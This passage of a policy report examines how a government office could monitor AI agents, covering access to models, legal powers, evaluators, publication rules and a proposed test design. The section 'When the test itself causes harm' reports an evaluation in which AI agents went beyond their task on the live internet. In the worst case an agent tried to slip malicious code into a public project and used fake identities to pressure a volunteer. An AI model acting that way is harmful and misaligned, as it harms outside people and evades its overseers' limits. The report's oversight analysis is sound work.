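None of the five appears to run a regular public test of agents on work such as housing claims. The OECD's indicators cover the abilities that this work requires, but they cannot show how an agent would handle a particular council's files.

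### What each kind of access makes measurable

A monitoring office can learn a lot as an ordinary customer. It needs help from developers for the rest.

| Access | What an office can measure | What it still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Reliability, price and tool use in ordinary work, and how well safeguards resist ordinary users | Abilities the safeguards block, and models still to come |
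| A version before release | The same things, in time to warn somebody | Changes the developer makes before launch |
| A version with safeguards off | Much more of what the model can do in dangerous fields | How easily the public could obtain that help |
| Usage data | Which tasks people delegate, whether tool calls work, and how often a person approves them | Use of other companies' models, and of open models that people run themselves |
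| Models used only inside a company | Abilities ahead of the market, and how much research the company has automated | Activity the company does not record or disclose |

An office needs test results with safeguards both on and off. Suppose a model with its safeguards off completes an attack in 40% of attempts, and the safeguards let one attempt in ten through. An attacker would then succeed in about 4% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, 50 of them give an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.96^50). If the developer closes the attacker's account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 18%. The office therefore also needs to know how quickly the developer detects and stops repeated misuse, which only the developer's own records can show.

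Usage data can also show whether people have begun using a capability for work with real consequences. A high score on a test of handling benefit claims matters more if the developer's records show that councils are connecting agents to payment systems. Monthly totals by type of task would be enough for most purposes. AISI's partnership with Google DeepMind, from late 2025, includes shared data access, which shows that agreements of this general kind are possible.

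Reports from developers can provide information that no test of a finished model can. In a 2023 paper published by GovAI, Mulani and Whittlestone proposed that companies report on capability tests and computing before training starts, during training and around release. They wanted at least a month's notice before training and again before release. They argued that direct access to models could not replace these reports, because companies run some tests that government lacks the staff or expertise to repeat, and because a report can arrive before the model exists.

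Internal models are the hardest to monitor. A company may use a model to write code or run experiments for months before selling a product based on it, and may never sell one. An office that tests only products would miss both the model's capabilities and the company's growing reliance on it. The office could ask for the same core tests on the strongest internal model, along with the number of agents running and the share of their work that people review. It would also need some of the underlying records, since a company's summary of its own automation is hard to check.

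### When the test itself causes harm

Some of this access makes testing more dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do.

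AISI ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but a person reviewing the code refused. AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

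The figures imply that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. This rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The mistake cannot fully explain the violations, since agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions.

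The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for this evaluation, and it admits that it did not reconsider the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

AISI has since stopped granting internet access by default, and staff must now justify it for each evaluation. It is also introducing live monitoring that can block actions outside the task, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

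A new monitoring office should not copy AISI's most dangerous tests. Testing an agent on housing claims requires a copy of the claims system, fake bank accounts and no access to the open internet. If the office needs evidence about hacking or biological weapons, it should get that evidence from a specialist body with the staff to contain such tests, and ask that body who would stop a test overnight.

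### Voluntary agreements and legal powers

AISI's access has depended on developers' goodwill from the start. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, developers made voluntary commitments on testing before release. According to Computer Weekly, by the following year MPs were worried by reports that AISI had been unable to get some of the models. Access later improved. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

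Then, in September, the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Washington wanted to be sure the models were secure before the companies shared them with partners. By 11 October it had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the British government said that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

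The interruption lasted only weeks, but that can be most of the warning time before a model's release. It also showed that developers' goodwill is not enough, because their home government can object.

The European Union relies on law, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

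These powers make access less dependent on goodwill, but they are not enough for a monitoring programme. The Commission can use them to investigate a particular model, whereas a monitoring office needs the same measurements every quarter. The rules also cover only models placed on the European market, so a company could avoid them by keeping its strongest model out of Europe. Officials would still have to build the tests, too. With full legal access to GPT-6 Astra but no cyber range, the Commission would have learned less about the model's hacking abilities than AISI did through a voluntary agreement.

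Illinois has passed a law on audits. In general, an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and described the results accurately, which suits a state with no testing institute of its own. But such an audit depends on the company's own tests. If the company never tested its agent on benefit claims, the auditor can confirm that the company followed its plan, but not how well the agent handles those claims.

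In Britain, the law is still unsettled. The Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that the government once promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. But in November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The MPs also noted that most leading models are developed by companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but in a dispute like September's, such a law would leave the companies facing conflicting demands from two governments.

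A government amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on 19 October, might give officials more access. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. It says secondary legislation and consultation will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* on the comment site UnHerd, reads the amendment as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The secondary legislation will determine which description is closer.

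If Britain creates legal powers, AISI may not be the right body to hold them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that becoming a regulator would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. The MPs want a separate regulator that could demand independent checks, pause risky training and block a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

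Separating AISI from the regulator would help, but developers would still have a reason to be less open with AISI once its findings could lead the regulator to block a release. Mulani and Whittlestone saw a similar danger in mandatory reporting, and also worried that companies might avoid tests that could reveal risks. They suggested giving companies assurances about how government would use the information. A regulator could also make such avoidance less of a problem by requiring certain tests.

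### Government, independent evaluators or the companies?

The best argument for a government body is that it can combine test results with secret intelligence and then get other officials to act. AISI argued the first point in 2024, citing the national security expertise available to state-backed evaluators. If an intelligence agency knows which systems a hostile group is trying to attack, AISI can test models on similar ones. AISI also got a response few outside researchers could expect when it wrote a letter to brief the prime minister on growing risks. It published the letter on 1 December 2026, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that the prime minister had asked it to do so and was setting up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

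A government body is also exposed to politics, as the dispute with Washington showed, and its own government may have other interests in the companies it tests. The Treasury's plans include a laboratory for detecting biological threats, supported by up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. There is no sign that this has influenced AISI, which named both companies' models when it disclosed the July incident, while it depended on them for access. Parliament should still be able to check for such influence, but in September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request to meet AISI had not been confirmed after almost two months.

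Independent evaluators such as METR, Epoch AI and Irregular are further from politics than government testers and can move faster. They can publish results that embarrass a minister and investigate those testers, as AISI has asked METR to do. But they have no guaranteed access either, and some also depend on developers for money. A company can control what the public learns, as when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment of its research. Several evaluators with different funders would be harder to influence than one, and a government could pay for some of their work without choosing the conclusions.

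AI companies see a model during training, know its internal uses and hold the records of what customers do with it. No outside body can match this access, and a company may notice a new ability months before anyone else can test for it. But companies also have the most to lose from a bad result. MPs heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Former employees described commercial pressures and contractual restrictions that can discourage staff from raising concerns.

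Because the three sources have different strengths and weaknesses, a government should use all of them and have each check another. The company could supply usage totals and its own test results, the government body could repeat the tests that affect public decisions, and an independent evaluator could rerun a random sample of those. If the company reports 90% on housing claims and the government body finds 70%, they should compare transcripts before either publishes a conclusion. The difference might come from the scaffold, the claims used in the tests, or an error by the government body.

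### Does security testing crowd out public services?

In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told MPs in a letter that the new name reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw AISI's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to AI in defence and national security (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*).

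Critics fear that ordinary services will get too little attention as a result. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) credits the government with reducing some national security risks but finds the rules on everyday uses patchy. Its examples include systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. These harms don't require a frontier model, so an institute that tests only the strongest models might miss them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) had already called for evaluations of AI in particular settings, carried out with the regulators of those sectors.

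On the other hand, AISI has studied voters, office work and emotional reliance on chatbots as well as weapons. Good public services can also depend on security, as when the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions cut off benefit claimants. The October package gave the AI Economics Institute, which studies effects on jobs and living standards, another £23 million over three years.

That is about a fifth of AISI's £120 million, which shows the government's priorities. The money for security might never have gone to testing housing agents, so this isn't evidence that security work crowded out such tests. But neither institute is responsible for regularly checking whether an agent wrongly refuses disabled tenants. A department could therefore lack this information even if total spending on AI research kept rising. The simplest remedy is to give service testing its own budget and staff,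 so that an urgent cyber test cannot absorb them.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

Publishing monitoring methods and results lets other people correct mistakes. Researchers can check the statistics, a developer can point out a badly configured scaffold, and a council can compare the results with its own. Councils also cannot prepare for a danger if only ministers have been told about it.

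Some information should remain secret. If an office publishes its test claims, later models may learn the answers. A full transcript of a successful attack could help criminals, and a training report could help a competitor. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed limiting unredacted company reports to a few trusted officials and agreeing beforehand who else could receive each piece of information. Companies that share information voluntarily would probably share less without such protections.

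Delaying publication can resolve part of the conflict. Before publishing its account of the July incident, AISI notified GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and contacted other affected parties. This gave them a chance to remove what the agents had left behind before the account was public. An office could handle other weaknesses the same way, provided that it sets a publication date at the start, because otherwise the delay may become permanent.

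### A minimum design

The following design draws together the evidence and proposals discussed so far. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes a small government office that sets the questions, keeps the data and publishes the results. Universities and companies could do some of the technical work, much as Whittlestone and Clark suggested, while AISI or a similar body runs the dangerous tests.

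1. **A core test set.** The office starts with five kinds of public work and collects 200 recent cases for each. Every quarter, it runs four leading models five times on every case, with a fixed scaffold and token budget. It replaces some of the cases each time, and reruns older models so that it can compare results across the change.
2. **A tool census.** Every month, the office saves a list of public agent tools, counts those that can change records or make payments, and installs a sample to see whether they work. It adds totals from agent platforms and banks if they agree to supply them.
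3. **Domain panels.** For each kind of work, a panel chooses the cases and decides which errors are unacceptable. The housing panel would include caseworkers, an official who runs the claims system and someone who advises tenants. The service department must have a seat, because it knows when the rules change and will have to act on the results.
4. **A publication rule.** The office publishes each result within 30 days, with the model version, budget, scaffold and margin of error. Developers can correct factual mistakes in a draft but cannot block it. If the office withholds a result, it publishes a one-line entry with the reason and a date for reviewing the decision.
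5. **A named recipient for each warning.** One official receives the warning and must reply in writing by a fixed date, stating what the department will do or why it will do nothing.

The computing would be fairly cheap. AISI reported an average cost of $10 a run for its long cyber tests in March. At that rate, 5,000 runs would cost $50,000 per model, and testing four models every quarter would cost $800,000 a year, roughly 1% of AISI's annual budget. Clerical cases may need fewer tokens than hacking tasks, so the cost could be lower. Most of the money would probably go on staff, including experienced caseworkers to decide the test cases by hand.

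The table pairs invented warnings with possible recipients. One recipient, the National Agentic Security Unit, is a new body with £40 million to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

| Warning | Recipient | Decision needed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent drafts housing decisions as accurately as caseworkers | Head of housing support | Whether to run a trial, and who would hear appeals |
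| A model update doubles the errors on claims from disabled tenants | The same official, with a copy to the equality regulator | Whether to suspend the update |
| Agents begin taking actions outside their instructions | Duty officer at the National Agentic Security Unit | Whether to shut them down and whom to notify |
| Many departments name the same company as their backup | Secretary of the Cabinet committee on AI | Which services would get priority |

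A recipient will sometimes be right to disagree with a warning. The head of housing might reply that an agent's good results leave out joint tenancies, which make up a third of the caseload. The office would then add joint tenancies to the next quarter's test. If the recipient does not reply by the deadline, the office should send the warning to the minister and publicly report that it went unanswered.
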